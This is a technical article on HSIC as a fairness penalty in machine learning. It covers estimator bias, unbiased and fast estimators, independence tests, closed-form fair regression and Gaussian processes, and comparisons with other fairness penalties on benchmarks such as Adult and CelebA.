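Suppose a model's scores have a variance of 0.04 and don't depend on sex. In a batch of $n/2$ women and $n/2$ men, the two average scores will still differ by chance. Each average has a variance of $0.08/n$, so their difference has a variance of $0.16/n$. With sex coded as 0 or 1, linear HSIC is the square of a quarter of this difference, so its expected value is $0.16/(16n)=0.01/n$. Chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel, because HSIC squares them.

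A real gap of $g$ between the groups' mean scores contributes $g^2/16$, which equals $0.01/n$ when $g=0.4/\sqrt n$. For general group shares and a score variance $V$, the gap that produces as much HSIC as chance alone is

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{V}{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

| Batch size | Expected HSIC from chance, equal groups | Equivalent real gap, equal groups | Equivalent real gap, one group at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
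| 128 | 0.000078 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| 512 | 0.000020 | 0.018 | 0.041 |
| 1,024 | 0.0000098 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| 4,096 | 0.0000024 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The first and third rows show the batch sizes that Shkabrii and colleagues used for images and for tabular data. Chance affects the estimate more when a group is rare, because a batch of 128 has only about six people from a 5% group, and their average score varies a lot from batch to batch.

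The same thing happens with any kernel. Under independence, the expected estimate is roughly the product of the two variables' variances in feature space, divided by $n$. For a Gaussian kernel, the feature-space variance of the predictions is 1 minus the average similarity of two independent predictions. If the scores are normally distributed with a variance of 0.04 and the bandwidth is 0.2, this variance is 0.42, and the expected estimate for two groups of equal size is $0.106/n$. At $n=128$, that equals the Gaussian HSIC of a real gap of 0.053, while the corresponding gap for the linear kernel is 0.035. The Gaussian figure is larger because the kernel compares the groups on more features, and chance produces differences in all of them.

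If this bias were constant, it wouldn't affect training, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient. But it is proportional to the variance of the scores, so a model can reduce it by making its predictions more alike. With a linear kernel, the expected batch penalty is

$$\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2 g^2 \;+\; \frac{\eta\,p(1-p)}{n}\,V_w,$$

where $V_w$ is the variance of the scores within each group. The second term penalises differences between people of the same group, which have nothing to do with demographic parity.

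With squared error, as calculated earlier, the penalty leaves a fraction $1/(1+\eta\,p(1-p))$ of the gap between groups if training can shift each group's predictions freely. By the same calculation, the second term leaves a fraction $1/(1+\eta\,p(1-p)/n)$ of the spread within groups if training can also shrink that spread freely. With equal groups, a penalty weight of 20 and a batch of 128, 17% of the gap and 96% of the spread remain. At a weight of 200, only 2% of the gap remains, but the spread falls to 72%, and the model has lost much of its ability to tell people apart within a group. A batch of 1,024 would preserve 95% of the spread at that weight. Large weights therefore need large batches or an estimator without the bias.

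### The unbiased estimator

Much of the bias comes from the diagonals of the two kernel matrices, which compare each person with themselves. Everyone is identical to themselves in both prediction and attribute, so these entries look like evidence of dependence. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, set both diagonals to zero and adjust the remaining terms. With $\mathbf K_0$ and $\mathbf L_0$ for the matrices with zero diagonals, their estimator is

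$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf K_0\mathbf L_0) + \frac{\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf K_0\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf L_0\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf K_0\mathbf L_0\mathbf 1\right].$$

The three terms correspond to those of the population formula. Song and colleagues prove that, for any sample size of at least four, the average of this estimate over random samples equals the population value.

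The unbiased estimate can be negative, although HSIC itself can't. Suppose two women score 0.2 and 0.8 and two men score 0.4 and 0.6, with linear kernels and sex coded 0 for women and 1 for men. The groups' means are equal, so the usual biased estimate is zero. In Song and colleagues' unbiased formula, the three terms are 0.48, 0.933 and 1.48, and the result is $(0.48+0.933-1.48)/4$, or about −0.017. When HSIC is zero, the unbiased estimates must average zero, so some must be negative unless all are zero.

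Negative estimates are awkward to report, and one can't take their square root to bound the gap between groups. Replacing them with zero reintroduces bias. When the estimator is used as a training penalty, however, negative values can be left unchanged. Its gradient, averaged over batches, is the gradient of the true HSIC, so on average it doesn't push people within a group towards the same score.

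*Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) describes a block estimator, which splits the data into blocks and averages the unbiased estimates from them. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If the scores are independent of sex, the usual biased estimate averaged over eight batches of 128 is still about 0.000078, eight times what a single batch of 1,024 would give. The average of the unbiased estimates tends to zero as more batches are included.

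Whether the bias matters depends on how HSIC is used. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) uses HSIC to train networks whose outputs should depend on the identity of an image, and it says the bias is not a concern for that purpose. The true value of HSIC is large in that setting, but a fairness penalty drives it towards zero, where the bias can be most of the estimate.

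### How quickly the estimate improves

Song and colleagues also prove that, for non-negative kernels with values of at most 1, the estimate lies within $8\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ of the true HSIC with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound is very conservative because it holds for every distribution. It guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% probability only for samples of about 2.4 million records or more. For a batch of 1,024, the bound at the same probability is 0.48, several times the largest HSIC possible for a two-group attribute coded 0/1.

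The rate in this bound is more informative than its constant. Kalinke and Szabó (2024), in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels*, prove that no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ on Euclidean data with kernels such as the Gaussian. They define HSIC as the unsquared distance, which is proportional to the gap in the linear two-group case. The usual estimator and the unbiased one both reach this rate. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, extend the limit to much more general data and to unbounded kernels.

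The equivalent gaps in the table above shrink at the same rate, so halving a gap takes four times as many records. No estimator can improve on this rate in general, although some can remove bias or reduce computing time.

### Computing cost

A kernel matrix for a batch of $n$ records has $n^2$ entries, so doubling the batch quadruples the work and the memory. A batch of 1,024 gives about a million entries, which take little time or memory. For all 45,222 records of Adult, the matrix would have two billion entries and take up about 8 gigabytes in single precision. The normalised version, NOCCO, also inverts an $n\times n$ matrix, and the work for that grows with the cube of $n$.

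With linear kernels on both sides, no kernel matrix is necessary. The code computes the cross-covariance matrix between the outputs and the group columns and squares its entries, at a cost that grows in proportion to $n$. Random features bring most of this saving to the Gaussian kernel. One draws $D$ random frequencies $\omega_j$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$ and random shifts $b_j$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and replaces each score $z$ by the $D$ numbers

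$$\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j z+b_j).$$

The inner product of two such vectors is close to the Gaussian kernel when $D$ is large, so the linear formula applied to these features approximates Gaussian HSIC. For a batch of 1,024 and $D=100$, the code computes about 100,000 feature values instead of about a million kernel values. If the frequencies are fixed, the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, and training could leave differences between groups that these features don't capture. Drawing new frequencies at every step avoids this.

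Another approach, the Nyström method, compares each record with a small set of landmark records instead of all the others. *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2023) applies it to HSIC, and Kalinke and Szabó show that an estimator of this kind also reaches the optimal $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The unbiased estimate can also be written as an average over groups of four records, and the "incomplete" estimator in *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* averages only a sample of these groups.

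### HSIC as a test of independence

The estimate is positive even for independent data, so judging whether it is evidence of dependence requires a reference point. A permutation test provides one by repeatedly shuffling the attribute among the people in the sample and recomputing HSIC. Shuffling breaks any link between the attribute and the predictions but keeps both sets of values. If 12 of 999 shuffled estimates are at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(12+1)/(999+1)$, or 0.013. The bias does not invalidate the test, because the shuffled estimates contain it too.

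Comparing HSIC with a threshold is faster. The R function that Verbyla and Desgranges document in *hsic.gamma* fits a gamma distribution with the mean and variance that HSIC would have under independence, and uses a quantile of that distribution as the threshold for the observed value.

For linear HSIC with equal groups and a score variance of 0.04, a test at the 5% level rejects independence when the sample gap in mean scores exceeds $1.96\times0.4/\sqrt n$. With 128 records the threshold is 0.069. If the true gap is 0.05, the test detects it only about 29% of the time, so a result that isn't significant is weak evidence of fairness. With 20,000 records the threshold is 0.0055, and the test will flag gaps too small to matter. The size of the gap is therefore worth reporting alongside the p-value.

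With a Gaussian kernel, the power of the test also depends on the bandwidth. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* ranks tests by their separation rate, the smallest departure from independence that a test can reliably detect across a class of distributions. The best test usually depends on how smooth the distributions are, which nobody knows in advance. Adaptive tests are designed to come close to the best rate without that knowledge.

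### Looking for disparities before training

One can also apply HSIC to the labels before training a model. In *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting*, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) propose doing this to decide which attributes need attention. They compute NOCCO between each column of a dataset and the labels, and flag a candidate attribute if its NOCCO is at least the median over all columns. To check the results, they train random forests and measure differences between groups in error rates and accuracy.

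On all four datasets, columns with a higher NOCCO generally had larger disparities, and a linear kernel gave consistent results. On COMPAS, the method flagged race and age but not sex. On law-school records, it flagged race but not sex, and the random forest's disparities by sex were very small. On Taiwanese credit records, it did not flag sex, education or marriage, and most of the disparities were below 10 percentage points.

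The median threshold is hard to defend. On Adult it was 0.064, and marital status and relationship exceeded it but sex did not. Yet the base rates for men and women in Adult differ by about 20 points, and a network trained on the prediction loss alone reproduces that gap. NOCCO between two binary variables is approximately their squared correlation, so it can be small even when the gap is substantial. For sex and high income in Adult, it is about 0.046. The threshold also depends on the other columns. In the credit data, past repayments predict default so well that the median rose to 0.279, so an attribute with the same link to the labels could exceed the threshold in Adult but not in the credit data.

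Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that several attributes usually treated as sensitive need not lead to disparate results, and that checking first can save effort. The ranking is useful for this check, and it drew attention to the value "Husband" in Adult as a proxy for sex. But whether an attribute is sensitive is a legal and moral question, and a weak link with the labels doesn't limit the disparity of a trained model. The naive Bayes classifier, for example, widened Adult's gap from 19 to 34 points.

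### Small values on the training data

A test of independence assumes that the model was not fitted to the data being tested. Training batches violate this assumption because optimization adjusted the model's weights to make HSIC small on those records.

Suppose a linear model is trained until the covariance between its scores and the attribute is exactly zero on $n$ records. The inputs' covariances with the attribute are slightly different in the population, so the population gap isn't zero. If the weights don't depend on these chance differences, the gap is typically about $\sqrt{V/(n\,p(1-p))}$, the same quantity as in the table. With 1,024 records, equal groups and a score variance of 0.04, it is 0.0125.

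But the weights do depend on the errors, because training reduces the prediction loss while keeping the measured covariance at zero. If the labels are related to the attribute, training tends to favor directions in which the sample understates the dependence. For a model with $d$ weights, the largest possible gap between the true covariance and a measured value of zero is about $\sqrt d$ times larger. With 100 weights and the same 1,024 records, it is about 0.125. Training is unlikely to reach this worst case, but a neural network has far more weights and can fit individual records.

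An estimate on held-out records from the same population avoids this problem, provided that nobody has used those records to choose the penalty weight or the bandwidth. The estimate describes only that population, so if the model later scores people from another region or decade, both the relation between the inputs and the attribute and the gap may differ.

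## Regression models with exact solutions

If the penalty uses a linear kernel on the predictions, a formula gives the exact weights for regression with squared error. It minimises the penalised objective on all the training records at once, whereas a neural network approaches its best weights in many small steps, each based on a noisy batch. Pérez-Suay and colleagues derived the formula for linear models and for kernel regression, and Li and colleagues later gave it a probabilistic interpretation. However, the linear kernel means that the penalty equalises only average predictions.

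### Fair linear regression

Let $\mathbf X$ be the matrix of input features and $\mathbf y$ the vector of targets, all with mean zero. A linear model with weights $\beta$ predicts $\mathbf X\beta$. If $\mathbf C$ is the matrix of covariances between the attribute's columns and the features, the covariances between the attribute and the predictions are $\mathbf C\beta$, and linear HSIC is $\|\mathbf C\beta\|^2$. The objective is

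$$\frac1n\|\mathbf y-\mathbf X\beta\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\|\beta\|^2+\eta\,\|\mathbf C\beta\|^2 .$$

Each term is quadratic in $\beta$, so setting the derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations with the solution

$$\beta=\big(\mathbf X^\top\mathbf X+\lambda\mathbf I+n\eta\,\mathbf C^\top\mathbf C\big)^{-1}\mathbf X^\top\mathbf y .$$

Without the last term in the brackets, this is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights. The ridge term $\lambda\mathbf I$ penalises every weight equally, while the fairness term penalises only combinations of weights that make the predictions covary with the attribute. Pérez-Suay and colleagues sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, so their penalty weight corresponds to $n\eta$ here.

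For example, take two uncorrelated features with variance 1 and a balanced attribute coded 0 and 1. The first feature has a covariance of 0.4 with the attribute and the second has none. Let $b_1$ be the first feature's weight under ordinary least squares, and set $\lambda$ to zero. Changing this weight to $\beta_1$ adds $(\beta_1-b_1)^2$ to the average squared error, and the penalty is $\eta(0.4\beta_1)^2$. The sum is smallest at

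$$\beta_1=\frac{b_1}{1+0.16\,\eta},$$

and the second feature keeps its weight. The gap between the groups' mean predictions is $0.4\beta_1/0.25$, or $1.6\beta_1$, so it shrinks in the same proportion. For $b_1=1$:

| Penalty weight η | Share of the weight that remains | Gap between group means | Added squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.89 |
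| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The weight never reaches zero, because the slope of the penalty goes to zero as the gap closes, but the slope of the error does not. This formula has 0.16 where the earlier one, for a model that can shift each group's predictions freely, had 0.25. The ratio of 0.16 to 0.25 is 0.64, the squared correlation between the feature and the attribute, so a feature that separates the groups less well needs a larger penalty weight.

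When several features covary with the attribute, the penalty acts on their combined effect. Suppose two features have covariances of 0.4 and 0.2 with the attribute, and both least-squares weights are 1. As η grows, the weights approach −0.2 and 0.4, not zero, because their contributions to the covariance, $0.4\times(-0.2)$ and $0.2\times0.4$, cancel. The penalty can thus reverse the sign of a feature's least-squares weight, which would be awkward to explain to an applicant whose score that feature lowers.

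The cancellation works best if the attribute itself is an input. In the one-proxy example, a model without the attribute can close the gap only by dropping the first feature, which adds 1 to the squared error. A model with the attribute can close it by subtracting 1.6 points from everyone coded 1, which adds only 0.64 to the error and keeps all the differences within each group. But setting people's scores by their sex or race is disparate treatment, so the more accurate model may be unlawful where the less accurate one is not.

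### Closing the gap completely

Equal means can also be a constraint instead of a penalty. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) identifies all the functions in a kernel space whose average is the same in every group and computes the one with the smallest squared error in closed form. In the one-proxy example above, that function's first weight is exactly zero.

They also allow a partial correction. If $g^*$ is the best unconstrained function and $g_0$ the best fair one, the mixture $(1-\alpha)g_0+\alpha g^*$ keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of every group's deviation from the overall mean. Its extra error is $(1-\alpha)^2$ times that of $g_0$, so halving the disparity adds only a quarter as much error as removing it.

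With two groups and no ridge term, the HSIC penalty produces exactly these mixtures, with $\alpha=1/(1+0.16\eta)$ in the example. The constraint is then easier to interpret, because α has a plain meaning and η does not. With more groups the two methods differ, because the penalty shrinks some gaps faster than others, whereas the method of Wei and colleagues shrinks them all by the same factor. Their method takes the attribute as an input and requires it to have finitely many values.

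### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression extends the method to nonlinear relationships. Its predictions have the form $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$, a weighted sum of the similarities between a new person's inputs and those of each training record. The kernel $k$ is separate from the two kernels inside HSIC, where the kernel on the predictions stays linear but the kernel on the attribute can be Gaussian.

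Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of input similarities and $\tilde{\mathbf L}$ the centred kernel matrix of the attribute. The predictions on the training records are $\mathbf K\alpha$, and the penalty is $\eta\,(\mathbf K\alpha)^\top\tilde{\mathbf L}(\mathbf K\alpha)/n^2$. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling a factor of $\mathbf K$ gives

$$\alpha=\Big(\mathbf K+\lambda\mathbf I+\frac{\eta}{n}\tilde{\mathbf L}\mathbf K\Big)^{-1}\mathbf y .$$

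The order of $\tilde{\mathbf L}$ and $\mathbf K$ matters. The formula in *Fair Kernel Learning* reverses them, but the proof that follows uses the order given here.

Pérez-Suay and colleagues tested both models on Adult, with 5,000 records for training, 5,000 for tuning and 16,281 for testing, and averaged 25 runs. They treated the yes-or-no label as a number and turned the predictions back into classes. The kernel model did better than the linear one, with a low error rate and almost no measured dependence on sex, or on sex and race together. Adding the sensitive attributes as inputs improved the kernel model's results, as expected from the cancellation argument, but hardly changed the linear model's.

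They also predicted contraceptive use among 1,473 married women in a 1987 Indonesian survey. They treated the wife's education, the husband's education, the number of children and media exposure as the sensitive attribute, one at a time. Achieving low dependence added 2–5% to the classification error. Both experiments measured fairness by dependence, not by the gap in selection rates.

### The Gaussian process form

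A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any outcomes, one assumes a prior in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by a kernel. Conditioning on the data gives a posterior distribution whose mean equals the kernel ridge prediction when λ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes.

Li and colleagues showed that the fairness penalty amounts to a different prior. Let $\mathbf f$ be the function's values at the training inputs. Under the ordinary prior, minus twice the logarithm of their probability density is $\mathbf f^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf f$ plus a constant. The penalty adds $\delta\,\mathbf f^\top\tilde{\mathbf L}\mathbf f$, where $\delta=\eta/(\lambda n)$. The sum is again quadratic, so it describes another normal distribution, and its covariance matrix is

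$$\big(\mathbf K^{-1}+\delta\tilde{\mathbf L}\big)^{-1}$$

instead of $\mathbf K$. Functions whose averages differ between groups become less probable in advance. Li and colleagues prove that a modified kernel extends this prior to the whole function, including its values for people outside the training data.

The two readings agree in the one-proxy example. With 100 records, a noise variance of 1 and η = 10, the modified prior for the first feature's weight has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 161, and the data contribute a precision of 100. The posterior mean is therefore $100/(100+161)$, or 38%, of the least-squares weight, as before.

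With 1,000 records, the prior's precision rises to 1,601 and the share stays at 38%. An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate, but this one tightens at the same rate. It also depends on the training inputs and attributes. It is therefore better understood as a policy expressed as a probability distribution than as a belief about the world.

With the same settings, the Gaussian process makes the same predictions as ridge regression. It also estimates uncertainty, and its kernel bandwidth and noise level can be chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded outcomes averaged over all the functions that the prior allows. Choosing the penalty weight η this way too would be risky, because biased outcomes are more probable under a model that can reproduce the bias. Li and colleagues set η by hand in their experiments.

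### A simulation with known bias

Real data rarely show what the outcomes would have been without discrimination. Li and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which the unbiased values are known. They drew $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z$ independently from a standard normal distribution, hid $z$ from the models, and set the sensitive attribute to $s=(x_1+z)/\sqrt2$. The true value for each person is

$$f=\operatorname{sign}\big((x_1-z)\,s\big)\,|x_2| .$$

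The true outcome does not depend on $s$. Since $x_1-z$ and $x_1+z$ are independent, the sign of $x_1-z$ is a fair coin toss whatever $s$ is, and it remains one when multiplied by the sign of $s$. The recorded outcome is the true outcome with noise, plus a constant if $s$ is positive and minus that constant otherwise. This is a simple model of historical bias that favours people with high $s$.

They compared standard training, the penalty at several weights, training without $s$, and training on cleaned inputs. The table gives the Gaussian process results. It reports fit as $R^2$, the share of variance the predictions explain, and a negative value means the model did worse than a constant guess.

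| Method | Fit to recorded outcomes | Fit to true values | Correlation with $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 0.612 | 0.356 | 0.386 |
| Penalty, η = 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.394 | 0.326 |
| Penalty, η = 20 | 0.506 | 0.472 | 0.223 |
| Penalty, η = 200 | 0.403 | 0.530 | 0.014 |
| Without $s$ as an input | 0.196 | 0.098 | 0.320 |
| Cleaned inputs | −0.009 | −0.011 | −0.010 |

At η = 200, the penalty reduced the correlation with the attribute from 0.386 to 0.014. Compared with standard training, it worsened the fit to the recorded outcomes by a third but improved the fit to the true values by half.

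Dropping the attribute left most of the correlation in place, because $x_1$, which has a correlation of 0.71 with $s$, still carried the bias. It also removed useful information. The true value is positive exactly when $|x_1|$ is larger than $|z|$, and a model can compute $z$ from $x_1$ and $s$. Without $s$, a model can use only the fact that a positive value is more likely when $|x_1|$ is large. Even the best possible predictor without $s$ could explain only a third of the variance in the true values.

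The ridge version did less well. At η = 200 its correlation with $s$ was still 0.107. Its fit to the true values was 0.321, down from 0.466 at η = 20 and slightly below its result under standard training. The two versions share a formula, so the difference presumably comes from how their settings were chosen. The ridge version used cross-validation, which picks the settings that best predict held-out recorded outcomes.

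The simulation's design favours the penalty because the true values are generated independently of the attribute. If they differed by group, a strong penalty would remove real differences along with the bias, which could make the predictions less accurate. The simulation shows that the penalty can recover a signal obscured by biased records, but not how often real records are biased in this way.

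### Why cleaning the inputs destroyed the signal

The cleaning method replaced $x_1$ with the part of it that is uncorrelated with $s$:

$$\tilde x_1=x_1-\frac{s}{\sqrt2}=\frac{x_1-z}{2} .$$

The cleaned feature $\tilde x_1$ is independent of $s$, but the sign of the true value is the product of the signs of $\tilde x_1$ and $s$. If $\tilde x_1$ is positive, for example, the true value has the same sign as $s$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A model given only $\tilde x_1$ and $x_2$ can determine the magnitude of the true value but not its sign, so its best prediction is always zero. The signal was in the combination of $x_1$ and $s$, and cleaning separated them before any model could use it. The penalty avoids this because it constrains the predictions and does not change the inputs.

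Not every way of cleaning has this flaw. In *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2021) clean the inputs after the kernel's feature map has transformed them. They subtract from each feature its average among people with the same attribute value and add back the overall average. Every linear predictor on the cleaned features has the same mean prediction at every attribute value. Ridge regression on these features also has an exact solution, $\alpha=(\mathbf O+\lambda\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf y$, where $\mathbf O$ holds the inner products between people's cleaned feature vectors.

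In the simulation above, a model using features of $x_1$ and $x_2$ cleaned in this way could still explain at least a third of the variance in the true values, if the kernel is flexible and the averages are accurate. Grünewälder and Khaleghi estimate the averages by setting aside half of the training data and dividing the attribute's range into cells. The method needs each new person's attribute to clean their features, so it raises the same legal question as a model that takes the attribute as an input.

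Their simulation supports the warning about recorded outcomes. Students have true grades between 1 and 4. In 90% of cases, the recorded grade is a point too low for a disadvantaged half of the class and a point too high for the rest, and the recorded pass decisions follow these altered grades. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, made fewer errors against the true decisions when it used cleaned features. On Adult, with a Gaussian kernel on the inputs, the cleaned features cut the measured dependence between predictions and sex from 0.14 to 0.06, but the error rate rose from 17% to 19%.

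### Crime and income

Li and colleagues also predicted the rate of violent crime in 1,993 US communities from 100 features. They scaled the target to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the mean gives a typical error of about 1. The sensitive attributes were the racial composition of each community and the average incomes of its racial groups.

| | Standard Gaussian process | With the penalty |
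| --- | --- | --- |
| Root mean squared error | 0.627 | 0.766 |
| Measured dependence | 0.050 | 0.0024 |

The dependence fell by a factor of 21 and the error rose by 22%. The share of variance in crime rates that the model explained fell from about 61% to about 41%. If the dependence measure is HSIC, as in the paper's other experiments, a 21-fold drop means the covariances shrank by a factor of only about 4.6.

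The model had a separate bandwidth for each feature, which shows how the penalty changed its use of the sensitive columns. A wide bandwidth means the predictions barely change with that feature. The bandwidths widened for eight of the ten sensitive columns, for example from 109 to 389 for average Black income. They narrowed from 6.7 to 2.5 for the white share of the population and from 53.9 to 9.7 for the Hispanic share. The fair model therefore relied more on these two columns than the standard model did, perhaps to offset proxies among the other features.

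The lost accuracy is hard to interpret. If recorded crime partly reflects where the police look, some of the 22% comes from no longer predicting police attention. If the records are accurate, it reflects worse predictions of crime. The data can't show which is true because, unlike the simulation, they don't include the true values. The units are also communities, so equal average predictions don't show how a model would treat individuals.

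For income, Li and colleagues used the Adult dataset with sex and race as the sensitive attributes, and compared the ridge and Gaussian process versions at seven penalty weights from 0 to 10. On both the crime and income data, the Gaussian process usually gave a lower error for the same dependence, with a larger advantage on income. The researchers suggest that crime is harder to predict, which leaves less to gain from better settings. The comparison is between two ways of tuning one penalty, and doesn't show whether HSIC is better than another fairness method or whether either version equalises selection rates.

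### Later comparisons

Li and colleagues left conditional dependence to future work. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022) addresses it with a normalised kernel measure of dependence conditional on the true label, which suits equalised odds. The exact regression solution of 2017 has become a baseline for newer methods.

In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) train neural networks with a penalty on the variance of the average prediction across attribute values. This is the same quantity as the partly normalised penalty of Li and colleagues when the attribute kernel is universal, but Petrulionyte and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network that predicts the main network's output from the attribute. They compared two versions of this method with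 linear HSIC and three other penalties.

One test used simulated data with a known answer. The mean of one feature follows a sine wave in the attribute, with any linear trend removed, so its covariance with the attribute is zero. Linear HSIC did not reduce this disparity because it penalizes only covariance. One of the two new versions stayed close to the best possible trade-off throughout.

On Communities and Crime, by contrast, linear HSIC and the two new methods gave the lowest errors for a given disparity over most of the range. The attribute had ten columns, covering race, age, foreign birth and limited English, and the model had 72 other features. A linear model with an exact solution therefore did about as well as neural networks. However, the dataset is small, with 1,994 communities, and the new methods fitted the crime rates on only half as many training records as HSIC did. On a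 benchmark of 21 larger regression tasks, HSIC was not among the two most successful methods at any of the three disparity limits.

A Gaussian kernel on the attribute could detect the sine wave, but the exact solution then requires the full kernel matrix. For the benchmark's largest tasks, that matrix has 4.4 billion entries. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore ran only the linear version, so neither the simulation nor the benchmark tests the kernel form that Pérez-Suay and colleagues found more accurate on income and contraceptive use.

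## Neural network benchmarks against other fairness penalties

Neural networks have no exact solution, so researchers compare HSIC with other penalties by training many networks and measuring accuracy and parity gaps on held-out records. The results depend heavily on the set-up. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracies earlier papers reported on the Adult dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points because researchers had prepared and split the data differently. It introduced a common protocol, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, which later comparisons that include HSIC have largely followed.

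### The rival penalties

Most rivals keep the objective of prediction loss plus a weighted penalty and change only the penalty.

The direct gap penalty is the absolute difference between two groups' mean predictions. Linear HSIC squares this difference, so under the earlier squared-error assumptions it always leaves part of the gap. Under the same assumptions, the direct penalty with weight $\eta$ reduces a gap $d$ to $d-\eta/(2p(1-p))$, so for equal groups a weight of 0.2 closes a gap of 0.4 completely. The variant DiffMCDP penalises a smooth version of the gap at the cut-off where it is largest.

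Prejudice Remover is the mutual-information penalty of Kamishima and colleagues. Like *FairITR*, adversarial debiasing trains an adversary, but on the main network's predictions instead of its hidden layer. MMD penalties measure the distance between the groups' mean embeddings, usually in the network's internal representation. MMD-B-Fair is an MMD penalty based on a statistical two-sample test.

Two other methods are less similar to HSIC. FairMixup trains on interpolations between records from different groups, and DRAlign aligns how a network's intermediate layers reach decisions across groups.

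The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is the newest rival. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average kernel similarities within each group and $c$ the average similarity between the groups. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = a+b-2c, \qquad D_{CS} = \ln a+\ln b-2\ln c .$$

MMD is the straight-line distance between the two mean embeddings, while $D_{CS}$ depends only on the angle between them. For the four people in the earlier example (women at 0.4 and 0.6, men at 0.1 and 0.9, bandwidth 0.2), the squared MMD is 0.935 and $D_{CS}$ is 2.47.

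### The common protocol

Han and colleagues restricted their benchmark to binary predictions and two groups. They standardised the numerical features, one-hot encoded the categorical ones, split the data at random and used the same network for every method. Training lasted about 150 steps. The learning rate fell tenfold every 50 steps, and training stopped once it was below 0.00001. They repeated each run with different random seeds and varied the penalty weight to get a curve of accuracy against unfairness for each method.

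They also checked whether the usual datasets contain a disparity to remove. In ten runs of standard training per dataset, the gap by sex was 16.7 points on Adult, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, it was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a penalty could seem to help or harm by chance. For predicting who moves house, it was 0.2 points. They advised against using six of the 15 datasets they checked.

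Across 45,079 runs by Han and colleagues, HSIC gave the best overall balance between accuracy and fairness, although it was not a popular baseline at the time. It was strongest on tabular data and relatively weaker on images. For most non-adversarial methods, a larger penalty weight reliably reduced the fairness gap, but the adversarial results were scattered and showed no consistent relation between the two. To combine datasets, they divided each method's scores by those of standard training and compared the results visually, so "best overall" is a judgement from plots rather than a measured margin.

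The gaps also varied much more between runs than accuracy did, so a comparison based on one run per method would be unreliable even where accuracy looks stable.

### HSIC on predictions in the 2026 comparison

Shkabrii and colleagues extended this protocol. They trained each method with five seeds, which changed the data split, initial weights and batch order. They chose each method's settings by the 95% rule described earlier, with average precision as the score to preserve. Average precision measures how well a model ranks actual positives above the rest. A random ranking scores about the share of positive labels, which is 25% on Adult and 51% on CelebA.

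The gaps below are in percentage points. The gap at the worst cut-off is the largest difference in selection rates at any threshold.

| Method | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: average precision | Adult: parity gap | Adult: gap at worst cut-off | Adult: average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 19.4 | 36.6 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 45.9 | 84.9 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 72.8 |
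| FairMixup | 37.2 | 83.1 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 72.9 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 37.1 | 80.4 | 3.7 | 15.0 | 73.1 |
| DRAlign | 31.7 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 19.8 | 73.6 |
| Prejudice Remover | 25.1 | 80.6 | 3.6 | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| HSIC on predictions | 23.9 | 81.3 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 73.0 |
| DiffMCDP | 20.4 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 73.6 |

HSIC cut the parity gap by 55% on CelebA and by 90% on Adult, and lowered average precision by 3.2 and 3.7 points, respectively. Only DiffMCDP had a smaller gap on CelebA. Only DRAlign and FairMixup had smaller gaps on Adult, but both left much larger gaps at the worst cut-off. FairSplit, which Shkabrii and colleagues propose, had parity gaps of 18.3 points on CelebA and 1.0 point on Adult.

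Small differences in this table mean little. HSIC and Prejudice Remover are 1.2 points apart on CelebA, and their standard deviations across seeds are 1.4 and 1.2, so five runs aren't enough to show a real difference between them. MMD-B-Fair's standard deviation on CelebA is 13.3 points. The researchers didn't run significance tests.

The 95% rule sets the same minimum performance for every method, but some methods finish closer to it than others. On CelebA, the minimum is an average precision of about 80.3. DiffMCDP finished at 80.6 and HSIC at 81.3, so part of DiffMCDP's lead in fairness may come from giving up more average precision. On Adult, HSIC finished almost exactly at the minimum.

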